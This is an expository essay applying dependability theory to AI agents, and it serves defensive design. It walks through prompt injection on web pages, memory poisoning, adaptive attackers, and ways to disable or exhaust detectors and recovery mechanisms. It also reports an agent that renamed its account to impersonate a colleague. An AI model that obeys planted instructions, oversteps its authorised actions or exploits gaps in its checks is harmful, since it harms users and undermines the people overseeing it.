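# Dependability theory under attack: fault models, error detection and recovery for AI agents

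## Faults, errors and failures, and how they apply to an AI agent

Dependability is the ability of a computing system to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. The field that studies it began with the unreliable components of the first electronic computers and now covers systems such as aircraft, nuclear plants and cash dispensers. It has a vocabulary for what goes wrong inside a system and techniques for keeping the service correct when that happens. Researchers have recently begun to apply both to AI agents, in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions over many steps. Agents read web pages, files and messages from strangers, some of whom write them to make the agent go wrong. Much of the quantitative practice of dependability, however, assumes that faults arise by accident.

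*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the vocabulary that most of the field uses. It continued an effort that began in 1980 with a joint committee of two professional bodies and led to a first synthesis by Jean-Claude Laprie in 1985. The theory has included attackers for more than thirty years. According to *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001), exploratory research on combining fault tolerance with defences against deliberate attack started in the mid-1980s, and a 1992 book led by Laprie listed malicious logic and intrusions alongside accidental faults. In 2004, however, Avižienis and colleagues observed that mathematical modelling still usually dealt with nonmalicious faults.

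### The chain from fault to failure

In this taxonomy, a system is anything that interacts with other systems, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. Those other systems make up its environment. A system's function is what it is supposed to do, and its service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the function.

A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Correct service is defined by the system's intended function, not by its written specification, which can describe that function badly. A system can therefore meet its specification exactly and still fail, and people may need to argue about whether it did.

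An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error. The definition includes "adjudged or hypothesized" because anyone who looks for causes can always ask for a further one, such as why the programmer made the mistake, and so has to decide where to stop. Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion". For example, a repair shop and a semiconductor physicist may stop at different points when they examine the same dead chip.

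A fault is dormant until something activates it. Suppose a programmer writes a faulty instruction into a rarely used routine. Nothing happens until some input reaches that routine; then the fault becomes active and produces an error, such as a wrong number in memory. Further computation turns that error into other errors. If one of them reaches the interface where users receive the service, the system fails. For any larger system that depends on this one, the failure is in turn a fault. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, draws the chain on one line, with a name for each arrow:

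fault → (activation) → error → (propagation) → failure → (causation) → fault → …

An error often causes no failure. A program may overwrite a wrong value before using it, never need it, or correct it from a second copy. An error that is present but undetected is called a latent error. Faults can also come from outside the system. An external fault usually does harm only through a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one in. A lack of shielding is a vulnerability to radiation, just as an unchecked buffer is a vulnerability to an attacker's script.

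### Attributes and means

Dependability has several attributes, and a system may need some more than others:

- availability: readiness for correct service
- reliability: continuity of correct service
- safety: absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity: absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability: ability to undergo modification and repair

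Security adds confidentiality, the absence of unauthorized disclosure of information, and combines it with availability for authorized actions and with integrity, where "improper" now means "unauthorized". Avižienis and colleagues treat all these attributes as matters of degree and probability, since no system has any of them absolutely. They therefore give a second definition of dependability, the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The attributes can also conflict. For example, a plant that shuts down at every doubtful reading is safer but less available.

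Engineers have four means of attaining these attributes. Fault prevention keeps faults from occurring or entering the system, for example through design rules and careful programming methods. Fault tolerance avoids service failures when faults are present. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults through testing before release and maintenance afterwards. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how many will occur and what their likely effects are. Engineers combine the four mainly because all are human activities and therefore imperfect. Prevention lets some faults through, removal misses some of those and sometimes adds new ones, and tolerance must handle the rest.

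### Detection and recovery

Fault tolerance normally consists of error detection followed by recovery. Detection signals that an error is present. It can run while the system delivers service or during a pause in service, when checks can also look for dormant faults. Recovery then turns a state that contains errors, and possibly faults, into one without detected errors or faults that could become active again. Because this definition covers only detected errors, a latent error can remain after a successful recovery.

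Recovery has two halves. The first, error handling, eliminates errors from the state, and it can take three forms:

- Rollback returns the system to a checkpoint, a state that it saved earlier. The checkpoint predates the detection of the error, but it need not predate the error itself. Pelliccione, Muccini and colleagues (2010), in *An Introduction to Software Engineering and Fault Tolerance*, accordingly describe the earlier state as one "assumed to be correct".
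- Rollforward moves the system into a new state without detected errors. Exception handlers in programming languages typically work this way, and they need fairly precise knowledge of what went wrong.
- Compensation uses redundancy that is already in the erroneous state. If three replicas compute a value and one is wrong, a majority vote yields the right value without any interruption of service.

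Fault handling, the second half of recovery, keeps the fault from producing the same error again. Diagnosis first identifies the fault's location and type. Isolation then excludes the faulty component from further service. Reconfiguration switches in a spare or reassigns the work, and reinitialization checks and records the new arrangement. Pelliccione and colleagues note that fault handling is usually much more disruptive than error handling, because some part of the system typically has to stop. But if it is skipped, a permanent fault is still there after a rollback, and the input that activated it once can activate it again.

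"Compensation" in this list has a second meaning that matters for agents. In transaction theory, which deals with operations on databases and other shared systems, it means a new action that offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment. The refund doesn't mask the error, because the payment still happened. From here on, "compensation of an effect" refers to the offsetting action, and "redundancy that masks an error" refers to the meaning in the list.

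### The parts of an agent

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a harness. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which builds the model's input, calls tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks and recovery.

The context is the input to one call of the model. It typically holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps and any tool results. Its length is limited, so on a long task the harness may drop or summarize older material. Memory is a store outside the context, such as a set of files or a database. The harness can bring items from memory back into the context later, sometimes in a different session. Tools are functions the harness can run, such as a web search, a mail client, a command shell or a payment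 service. Some tools only fetch information, while others cause external effects, which are changes outside the agent that restoring the agent does not undo.

In each step, the harness assembles the context and passes it to the model. The model produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and the harness runs the call. The result goes into the context, and perhaps also into memory, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. Wang and colleagues call the resulting sequence of states, actions and observations a trajectory.

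Deciding whether an agent has failed requires a statement of correct service. Wang and colleagues write a task specification as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is a condition that the final state must meet, I is a set of invariants that must hold throughout the run, A is the set of authorized actions and B is the resource budget. A run completes the task if G holds at the end. It complies with policy only if, in addition, every action belongs to A and the invariants in I hold. An agent that books the right hotel with a credit card it had no permission to use has completed the task but has still failed, because it used an unauthorized action. The specification may also permit a run to stop safely and hand the question to a person.

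Errors are hard to avoid in long tasks. If a task needs N steps and each is correct with independent probability p, the chance that all are correct is p^N, which for p = 0.99 drops below one half at 69 steps. This is only a baseline, because real steps depend on one another and a run can recover from errors. Wang and colleagues therefore add a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 or returns to the clean state with probability r. After 100 steps, the chance that the run has not failed is about 0.1 when r is zero and about 0.6 when r is 0.25. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how much detection and recovery can matter even when the rate of new errors stays the same.

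### An accidental fault in one run

Suppose that in September a user asks an agent to book a hotel for a workshop. The invitation in the user's mail gives the date as 03/11, meaning 3 November. The model tends to read such dates in the American order, with the month first. This tendency is an internal fault that has lain dormant through every earlier task in which dates were spelled out.

The invitation enters the context and activates the fault. The model writes "workshop: 11 March" into its plan, and this entry is the error. The error propagates when the model searches for rooms in March, picks one and fills in the booking form. The agent has not yet failed, because nothing wrong has reached anyone outside. It fails when the harness submits the form and the hotel receives a booking for the wrong night. That failure is an external fault for the user's expense system, which pays the deposit.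 An investigator could instead call the ambiguous date the fault and the model's reading habit the vulnerability. Both accounts are legitimate, and they suggest different repairs.

The agent could have detected the error from the invitation, which might have mentioned the autumn, or from the confirmation page, which showed a date six months away. Once the error is detected, rollback would return the agent to a checkpoint from before it opened the mail, but it may well read the date the same way again. Rollforward would correct the plan to 3 November and continue. If the invitation carried a calendar file with an unambiguous date, that redundancy could have masked the error from the start. Fault handling would aim to prevent the error from recurring, for instance by having a parser that knows the sender's country read dates instead of the model. None of these measures cancels the room in March.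 Cancelling it is compensation of an effect, and the hotel may keep the deposit.

Agents go wrong in roughly this way. Wang and colleagues report that agents in a simulated vending business went wrong partly because they misread delivery schedules. In their own study, they traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks, to the point where the fault entered. In the larger of their two collections, which supplied 88 of those runs, the median fault entered 18 percent of the way through the run, so the error usually had a long time to spread. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on the contradiction in only 7. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

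These figures call for some caution because a language model did the annotation and the study includes no check of its agreement with human annotators. The runs took place in sandboxes and almost never touched a shared system, so they provide little evidence about external effects. Wang and colleagues describe a separate case with an external effect. An agent in a simulated company was told to ask a colleague for the location of some code. It renamed its own account to that colleague's name, sent the question to a different person and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back.

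### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection is text planted in content that an agent reads so that the agent acts on it as an instruction. In the hotel example, a hotel's web page might contain a line telling any AI assistant to send the user's itinerary to some address. The attack is possible because the user's request and the page's contents both reach the model as text in one context, and the model may follow either. Wang and colleagues locate the damage at the boundary between data that informs a decision and authority that permits an effect. In dependability terms, the planted line is an attack, a malicious external fault, and the model's tendency to follow instructions from any source is the vulnerability. If the attack succeeds, it causes an intrusion, an internal fault introduced by the attacker.

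Memory poisoning places such material, or a false statement, in the store from which the agent later retrieves information. The attacker may write to the store directly or use a prompt injection to make the agent write the record itself. An ordinary integrity check helps little, because it can confirm only that nobody has altered the record since the agent stored it. The poisoned record can then stay dormant across many sessions, until a task's query retrieves it. By then the page or message that carried the attack may be gone. Starting a fresh context offers no protection, because the harness will load the record into it.

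## What changes when an attacker makes the fault

A misread date and a poisoned memory record lead to failure along the same chain, and the same vocabulary describes both. But when somebody makes faults on purpose, five assumptions that engineers use to predict how often a fault will lead to failure become doubtful: that chance decides when a fault becomes active, that separate components fail independently, that a fault soon passes, that a mechanism's success rate stays constant, and that faults hit the mechanism itself only by coincidence. Most of these assumptions matter because they affect coverage.

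### Coverage and assumption coverage

Coverage is the probability that a fault-tolerance mechanism works, given that a fault or error of the stated class has occurred:

c = P(mechanism works | a fault of the stated class has occurred)

Coverage, the share of faults a system handles successfully, often limits its dependability more than the number of spares does. If a computer has ten spares but the switch to a spare works only 99 times in 100, about one fault in 100 still stops the service. Avižienis and colleagues describe poor coverage as a drastic limit on how far dependability can improve.

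Designers state in advance which class of faults they expect, but faults outside the stated class may also occur. Assumption coverage, a, is the probability that a fault that occurs is one the fault model assumed. If a mechanism is useless outside its class, the chance that it handles a given fault is a × c. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.999, this is just under 0.9, and no improvement to the mechanism can raise it above 0.9.

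Avižienis and colleagues split assumption coverage into two parts. Failure mode coverage concerns how a failed component behaves. A harness may be built for broken tools that return an error message or nothing, and have no defence against one that returns a false price in the correct format. Failure independence coverage concerns whether components fail separately. A harness that takes the majority answer of three copies of a model relies on at most one copy being wrong, but all three may misread 03/11 as 11 March when it means 3 November.

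Designers can improve failure mode coverage by assuming worse behaviour. The extreme case is the Byzantine fault, after which a component may behave arbitrarily and send different information to different parties. This assumption requires more redundancy and more complicated mechanisms, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that the resulting system can be less dependable overall. In *Intrusion-Resilient Middleware Design and Validation*, Verissimo, Correia and colleagues discuss the same choice for systems that must keep working while an attacker controls some of their machines. Assuming that components only crash or run late fits accidental faults well, because ordinary systems mostly fail in benign ways. Verissimo and colleagues advise against this assumption for attacks unless designers have a trustworthy way to justify it, because a hacker's behaviour is hard to model.

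### Activation stops being a matter of chance

An activation pattern is the input that makes a dormant fault active. Suppose one input in a billion activates some flaw, and that users supply inputs at random. The probability of at least one failure in a million uses is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

and the developers might reasonably leave the flaw alone. If an attacker knows the pattern and can deliver it, the probability is 1 on the first attempt. The rarity of the pattern in ordinary use no longer matters.

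An attacker who doesn't know the pattern has to search for it, and the number of attempts needed depends heavily on feedback. If the pattern is a nine-digit number, blind guessing takes about 500 million attempts on average, but 90 are enough if the system's responses reveal whether each digit is right. How badly the assumption of random activation fails therefore depends on what the attacker knows and can observe.

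A study of accidental hardware faults also shows how differently random faults and deliberately chosen ones can affect an agent. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) corrupted the weights of three language models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. For each faulted run, they picked one weight at random and flipped two of its bits, because the error-correcting memory of modern graphics processors can repair single flips. The weight stayed corrupted throughout the run, while the harness and the tools worked normally. The study comprised 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of them with a fault, on 218 tasks from three benchmarks.

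On average, the faults reduced accuracy modestly. In a benchmark of smart-home commands, the main model's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 71.4 percent, although its mean output grew by half. Agents could recover only in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which they use tools over several turns. There, they produced an invalid tool call in 2.3 to 61.4 percent of faulted runs, depending on the model, and still completed the task in 3.3 to 25.9 percent of those runs. Some agents detected that the intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call, while others compared the call with the tool's definition and rewrote it.

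In 1.3 to 11.3 percent of faulted runs, the model repeated a single token (a word or word fragment) until it reached its output limit. No agent recovered from this, partly because the benchmark ends a run when a turn contains no valid action.

AgentDojo also plants prompt injections in what the agent reads. Among runs that solved the user's task, random faults changed the injections' success rate by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. Rubey and colleagues then selected one fault that had led to a successful injection and replayed it across all AgentDojo samples. The injections' success rate rose from 31 to 43 percent overall, and from 57 to 92 percent on tasks set in Slack. The share of user tasks solved went from 56 to 58 percent, so a test on ordinary tasks would not have exposed the corrupted model.

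This is a single fault, chosen because it had already done harm, and the experiment had no attacker trying to flip bits. Still, it shows that an average over random faults can hide one that an attacker would choose.

### Separate components can fail together

Redundancy makes failure rare only if the components fail independently. If two components each fail in one run out of a thousand, and their faults are independent, both fail in the same run once in a million. Avižienis and colleagues contrast independent faults with related faults, which have a common cause. Related faults generally produce similar errors, meaning errors that the detection mechanism in use cannot tell apart. The resulting failures are common-mode failures, and a vote among replicas cannot correct them when most of the replicas give the same wrong answer.

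An attacker can make many components fail from a common cause. The same exploit works on every machine that runs the same software, and one instruction planted in a page can mislead every agent that reads it. Verissimo and colleagues conclude that the potential for common-mode faults makes probabilistic assumptions risky when faults are malicious, especially assumptions about how many components will be faulty and of what type. A designer might assume that a few faulty machines will behave arbitrarily and the rest will only crash. Observed frequencies can support that assumption for accidental faults, but an intelligent attacker has no reason to conform to it.

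This difficulty remains even if the designer assumes Byzantine faults. Byzantine agreement protocols allow a failed component to do anything, but they still limit how many components may fail. They therefore improve failure mode coverage, but the designer must find another way to justify assuming that components fail independently.

### A retry may meet the fault again

Rollback and retry work when the conditions that activated a fault do not return. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if its activation is reproducible and elusive if it is not. In their account, most development faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Rollback has therefore proved adequate for them. Intermittent faults need no isolation, but if the error returns after a rollback, the fault is not intermittent and the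 system should isolate it.

A planted instruction stays on its web page, so an agent that retries the task will read it again. Language models' output is often partly random, so the same page may mislead a model on one attempt and not on the next, and retries can then help the attacker. If the instruction succeeds with probability 0.2 at each independent reading and the agent reads the page five times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The attacker can also mislead the diagnosis by serving the malicious page once and a harmless version afterwards, so that the error does not recur and the fault looks intermittent.

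Agents handle persistent faults badly even when nobody is attacking them. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. They put a program between the agent and the tool that could replace the tool's reply with an error message, alter the reply, delay it or withhold it. To get a realistic mixture of faults, they classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP software. They tested two sizes of one model with three harnesses, three conditions and 25 tasks, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 1,350 runs.

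With faults present, the average task-completion score, as judged by another language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished more than 90% of runs, so most of the loss came from poor answers in finished runs. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

Permanent faults, which recur on every call until someone repairs the tool, made up 91.3 percent of the mixture. The agents nevertheless tended to treat failures as temporary. After a failed call, they tried the same tool again in 21 percent of cases, switched to another tool in 57 percent and stopped calling tools in the rest. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, which came mostly from one harness and the larger model, no agent distinguished a permanent error from a temporary one. One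 agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

These results cover misconfigured servers, outages and malformed replies. Iannillo and colleagues deliberately exclude attackers, and concede that an intelligent adversary could exploit patterns missing from their mixture. If one did, the loss they measured would understate the worst case.

### Coverage responds to the attacker

Engineers often estimate coverage by fault injection, in which they introduce a sample of faults deliberately and count how many the mechanism handles. The resulting figure is an average. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all faults, and the mechanism handles that kind with probability cᵢ, then

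c = Σ pᵢcᵢ

For accidental faults, coverage can be a useful constant as long as the mix of faults in the test resembles the mix in service. If a detector faces 100 equally common kinds of fault and always catches all but one, its coverage is 0.99. An attacker who discovers the gap will use only the kind that the detector misses. That kind's share pᵢ then rises to 1, and coverage against that attacker falls to zero even though the detector hasn't changed.

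An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack in response to it. Against such an attacker, the relevant figure moves from the average towards the smallest cᵢ that the attacker can find and exploit. The attacker may also invent a kind of fault that no sample included, which reduces assumption coverage.

Attackers also change the value of an improvement. Suppose developers find a set of faults that their detector misses and improve the detector so that it catches half of them. If the faults are accidental and equally common, the number of missed faults falls by half. But attackers can switch to the faults it still misses, in which case the improvement only delays them and makes them work harder. That may still be valuable, but counting missed faults doesn't measure it. Whether attacks can be assigned probabilities at all is a separate measurement problem.

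### Detection and recovery become targets

A detector can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. When faults are accidental, a service failure usually goes undetected only if the detector happens to be out of order at the same time. If a dangerous fault and a broken detector each occur independently in one run out of a thousand, both occur together in about one run in a million. An attacker who can disable the detector will do so before causing the fault, so the two then coincide every time.

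An attacker can also exploit false alarms. Triggering them repeatedly can keep a system in recovery or lead its operators to turn off the detector. Verissimo and colleagues describe a related danger in long-lived replicated systems. A continuing series of attacks can use up replicas faster than the system restores them, until too few remain to give correct service. They call this an exhaustion-failure, whether the exhaustion is accidental or provoked.

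An agent's error detection and recovery mechanisms often share inputs or storage with the part they protect. A second language model that checks the first may read the same planted instruction. If the harness saves a checkpoint after an attacker poisons the agent's memory, rolling back to it restores the poisoned record along with the useful state. Verissimo and colleagues write that error propagation in an attack is "the rule rather than the exception", with delayed detection and intrusions that advance step by step.

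Designers have nevertheless long had to protect fault-tolerance mechanisms against faults of their own. Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance a recursive concept for this reason, and their examples of safeguards include replicated voters, self-checking checkers and stable memory for recovery programs. An attacker makes the task larger, because occasional protection against random breakdowns will not stop somebody who targets the checker.

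### The objection from ordinary software faults

Several of the assumptions above come from hardware, where parts wear out separately and a stray particle flips a bit once. Software doesn't fail this way, because every copy of a program contains the same bug and the same input may activate it in all of them. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical channels as a defence against physical faults, but require design diversity (separate designs and implementations) against solid development faults. A critic can reasonably reply that software engineers faced correlated and repeatable faults long before they considered attackers.

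Data on agents support the critic. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 repositories of agent software. They sampled 385 faults in proportion to repository type, coded them by hand, and identified 34 fault types and 12 root causes. Of 145 practitioners surveyed, 83.8 percent thought the classification broadly covered the faults they had met.

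The most common root cause, at 28.0 percent, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the format the next one expected. The second, at 21.9 percent, was dependency drift, in which an outside library changes and software that relies on it stops working. Dependency drift caused 26 of the 28 faults that appeared as installation errors. A library update can introduce the same fault into every agent that installs it, with no attacker involved.

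Accidental faults are not reliably transient either. In Iannillo and colleagues' own mixture, 91.3 percent of faults were permanent, and they cite a study of 520 software faults from 18 space missions in which 61.4 percent were reproducible. Such counts probably overstate how many faults persist, because people tend to report the faults they can reproduce, a bias that Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge. Shah and colleagues also removed non-reproducible issues from their collection as noise. Even so, a designer who assumed that accidental faults were independent and short-lived would often have been wrong.

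None of the 12 root causes is malicious, but this is weak evidence of how common attacks are, because the sample consists of defects that developers discussed and fixed in public. Some practitioners in the survey, when asked what the classification lacked, raised prompt injection that spreads from agent to agent. Shah and colleagues recommend redundancy and retries for failures at the boundary with outside services. Both are sensible when a service is unreliable, but if an attack comes through that boundary, an agent that retries reads it again, and redundant copies may all accept it.

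The objection therefore refutes any claim that only attackers cause correlated or persistent faults. But attacks still differ from accidental faults. If two teams write a program separately, a single input may rarely defeat both versions, but an attacker who has found a different flaw in each can send each version its own trigger at the same time. Diversity makes this harder but doesn't ensure that the versions fail independently. A malicious page can also disappear because somebody has started to look for it, which an ordinary bug doesn't do.

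### The objection that the theory already includes malice

Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 likely combinations of fault properties and put malicious faults in their own classes. Malicious logic includes Trojan horses, logic bombs, viruses and worms. Intrusion attempts come from outside the system and can be physical, such as heating a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that permit a security violation. The researchers consider fault tolerance applicable to every class, and they cite schemes for tolerating intrusions, such as scattering fragments of information across machines or using servers of different designs.

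Dependability theory already includes attacks as a class of fault, and Verissimo and colleagues build their systems on its pattern of errors, detection, masking and recovery. They also argue that tolerating intrusions is not just another case of tolerating accidents, because several of the models used for accidents are inadequate for malicious faults. These positions are compatible because a taxonomy establishes that a class of fault exists and how it differs from others, while predicting a fault also requires knowing how often it will occur and which form it will take.

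The 2004 paper acknowledges this gap. It reports that engineers regarded evaluating security against intentional faults as infeasible or as yielding insignificant results, because there was no accepted basis in probability theory for it. It says the same about safety with respect to accidental development faults, so difficulty in quantifying security or safety is a poor test of whether an attacker has changed anything.

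### A difference of kind or of degree

A better test is whether the source of faults depends on the defence. Developers may not know how likely a user is to trigger an accidental bug, but users do not choose their inputs to get past the error detector. Developers can therefore watch the system for a year and learn something about the next, if its use stays similar. When an attacker adapts, last year's record describes attacks on last year's defence, and publishing an improved defence gives the attacker a reason to try something else.

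By this test, the claims about activation and constant coverage survive both objections and mark a difference in kind, because both concern an input that somebody chooses with the defence in mind. Correlation and persistence are mostly differences of degree, since ordinary software faults already have both properties, although an attacker can coordinate and hide faults in ways that a bug cannot. Attacks on the mechanisms differ partly in degree and partly in kind. Engineers have always had to protect detectors against breakdown, but an attacker can time the breakdown to come just before the faults that the detector is supposed to detect.

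How much a deliberate fault differs from an accidental one depends on the attacker. An attacker who plants one instruction on thousands of pages, without knowing which agents will read them, is much like an environmental hazard to any single agent. Past frequencies may predict future ones fairly well until the attacker studies the results and adapts. An attacker who can test thousands of variations against a copy of the defence is at the opposite extreme.

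Some assumptions hold up better because they do not rest on how often faults occurred in the past. Verissimo and colleagues propose that designers build a few small components whose construction restricts how they can fail, and let the rest of the system fail arbitrarily. An agent's harness could likewise contain a payment function that refuses any sum above 100 euros. An attacker who misleads the model with text still could not make a larger payment without finding a flaw in the harness or another way to pay. To justify such an assumption, the designers need to examine the payment function and every route around it.

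## What a fault model for an AI agent must specify

A payment function that rejects large sums protects an agent only against the faults its designers had in mind. A fault model records which faults those are, where they may occur, how they behave and within what limits. Any claim about detection or recovery holds only for the faults the model covers. Avižienis and colleagues expect a dependability specification to name the classes of fault that may occur and the environment in which the system will run. They add that the specification's writers may mistakenly leave out a class.

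### Two classes of malicious fault

In the 2004 taxonomy, a fault is malicious if a person introduces it to cause harm. That person may want to halt the service, obtain confidential information or modify the system improperly.

The taxonomy's two classes, malicious logic and intrusion attempts, both have counterparts in agents. Malicious logic can enter during development, for instance when developers install a tool whose description contains a hidden instruction. A poisoned memory record is more like a virus, because it arrives during use and then stays. Text planted on a web page is an intrusion attempt, because it comes from outside the system's boundary. An administrator who exceeds her rights also makes an intrusion attempt, because she is outside that boundary too.

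These classes help designers draw up a list, but they don't show how an attack gets from outside a system to inside it. MAFTIA, a European research project on systems that stay secure even when some attacks succeed, modeled that step.

### Attack, vulnerability and intrusion

Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues (2004), in *Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware*, treat an intrusion as a fault with two causes:

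attack + vulnerability → intrusion → error → failure

An intrusion requires both an attack and a vulnerability, so designers who cannot eliminate one can still prevent the intrusion by eliminating the other. If both efforts fail, the system has to tolerate the intrusion. A language model's tendency to follow instructions in any text it reads is hard to remove, so designers of agents depend heavily on limiting what reaches the model and on tolerating the intrusions that still occur.

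MAFTIA calls code that acts on the attacker's behalf an "attack agent", a term unrelated to AI agents. Some attack agents are always active, some start when an unsuspecting victim runs them, and others, such as a poisoned memory record, activate on a particular date or input.

The model also applies at several levels. A security failure of one component is an intrusion into the larger system that contains it, where it may act as a further attack, open a new vulnerability or leave an attack agent behind. For example, if one agent summarizes mail for another and a planted email makes it write a false summary, the first agent has failed, and its summary is an attack on the second.

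Veríssimo and colleagues also distinguish theft of privilege, in which the attacker gains access rights, from abuse of privilege, the improper use of authorized operations. Prompt injection often leads to abuse. The agent sends the email or makes the payment with its own valid credentials, so checking them doesn't reveal the problem.

### Hybrid fault models

Designers who assume that components only crash or run late will probably underestimate an attacker. But protocols that allow for arbitrary behavior by any component are slow and complex. A hybrid fault model assumes that most components may behave arbitrarily, but that a few can fail only in limited ways. Designers then have to build those few so that the assumption holds.

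In MAFTIA, most of each computer was exposed to attack. One protected component was a smart card that held keys and ran some functions of the access-control service. Another was a circuit board with its own processor and a private network, which gave the computers reliable clocks and a channel for short, ordered messages. An attacker could take over a computer without getting inside the board.

The project's researchers distinguished trust, which is one component's reliance on another's properties, from trustworthiness, which is how far the other component deserves that reliance. They assumed that the smart card was tamper-proof and asked separately how good that assumption was (its coverage). A fault model should likewise include a reason for trusting each trusted component. For example, the assumption that the payment function is correct needs supporting facts, such as that it has 200 lines,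 that two people have reviewed them, and that the agent cannot write to them.

Veríssimo and colleagues assume that nobody can subvert the board, but they concede that an attacker may interfere with communication between the board and software on the same computer. Agents have the same weakness. A protected payment function receives its arguments from an unprotected language model, so it will pay the wrong account if the model supplies the wrong number, unless it can check that number against another source. For operations too valuable to accept even this risk, MAFTIA used protocols that rely on no single component and work as long as fewer than a third of the participants are faulty.

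### Correct service

A fault model also has to state what correct service is. It can use the specification S = (G, I, A, B) from the trajectory study by Wang and colleagues, which consists of a goal, invariants, authorized actions and a budget. All four parts matter under attack. An attacker may let the agent reach G, since a finished task attracts less attention, while making it break an invariant or take an action outside A. An attacker can also use up the budget with a page that makes the agent repeat the same steps.

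The specification must also refer to facts that an attacker cannot change, a requirement that is easy to miss when considering only accidental faults. If it requires the agent to pay each supplier at the account stored in memory, an attacker who alters the memory also alters what counts as correct, and a payment to a thief meets the specification.

In MAFTIA, a security policy contains goals and lower-level rules. Violating a goal is a failure, while violating a rule indicates an error that could lead to one. If designers counted every rule violation as a security failure, no system could tolerate an intrusion. An agent's harness might, for example, forbid tool calls that contain an account number copied from an email. A call that breaks this rule has not yet harmed anyone, and the harness can still stop the run.

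### The parts that may be faulty

For each part of an agent, the fault model has to say whether it may be faulty and how badly:

- The language model may produce any output. In the hardware experiments by Rubey and colleagues, some corrupted models stayed fluent and issued well-formed calls that did the wrong thing, so a check of the format would have passed them.
- The context and the memory may hold false or hostile content. Shah and colleagues placed 67 of their 385 accidental faults here, including corrupted context and stored records with inconsistent times. An attacker would take more care to leave the record looking normal.
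- Tools may fail in timing or in content. Iannillo and colleagues use this division for replies that arrive late or never and replies that arrive but are wrong or unusable. An attacker who runs a tool can also answer correctly during tests and falsely afterwards.
- Other agents may pass on false statements or instructions, and may tell different recipients different things.
- The harness may contain ordinary bugs. Shah and colleagues found 48 faults at the interface between agent software and model providers, with effects such as truncated prompts and unintended tool calls.
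- The human approver may be absent or careless, or may judge correctly on the basis of a misleading summary that the agent wrote.

The bug counts suggest that designers should trust only a small part of the harness and treat the rest like any other software, although they will probably want to trust all of it because it enforces everything else.

### What the attacker can read, write, time and repeat

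Most fault models for agents begin with what an attacker can write. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), a study of operating-system defences, models an attacker who can place any content in the documents, pages, messages and tool outputs that an agent reads, but who has no direct access to the computer or its kernel. The study assumes that such content can compromise the agent, and examines what a compromised agent can then do to its own stored state.

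What an attacker can read determines how fast they can learn. An attacker who sees an error message explaining why the harness refused a call learns which rule to work around next. Even the timing of a message can leak information, as Dongol (2026) shows with a small example in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. A user approves the exact text of a reply, and the harness will send only one message, which must match that text. A planted instruction makes the language model try to send a private value first. If the value differs from the approved reply, the harness refuses it and sends the approved reply at the usual step. If the two are equal, the injected message goes out one step early. The attacker receives the same single message either way, but an attacker who can time it learns whether the private value equals the reply.

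Attackers can also choose when to act, such as just before a deadline or while the approver is on holiday. The fault model must separately specify how many attempts an attacker can make, because unlimited attempts and a single attempt per sender require quite different defences, even if the emails are similar.

### Dormancy, spread and number

A fault model should state the longest time a fault can lie dormant, because that time determines how far back logs and checkpoints must reach. An attacker who chooses the trigger can wait indefinitely, so observed delays don't establish an upper limit. Designers can impose one, for example by having the harness delete unconfirmed memory records after 90 days. No such record can then lie dormant for longer, provided nothing copies it first.

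The model must also state how errors spread. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes a notation that suits both robots and software agents. It divides a system into seven layers: physical plant, sensing, data, computation, action, external environment and timing. Each layer can fail by corruption, delay, omission, replay or what the paper calls coupling abuse. A failure path is then a sequence

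π = [(ℓ₁, m₁), (ℓ₂, m₂), …, (ℓₙ, mₙ)]

in which each ℓ is a layer and each m is the way it fails. A relation Φ, which the designers write for their own system, states which pair can lead to which. A false memory record that leads to a wrong decision and then a wrong payment would be [(data, corruption), (computation, corruption), (action, corruption)]. If the payment function checks the record against an independent source, the designers can delete the last link from Φ, provided the source does not depend on the record.

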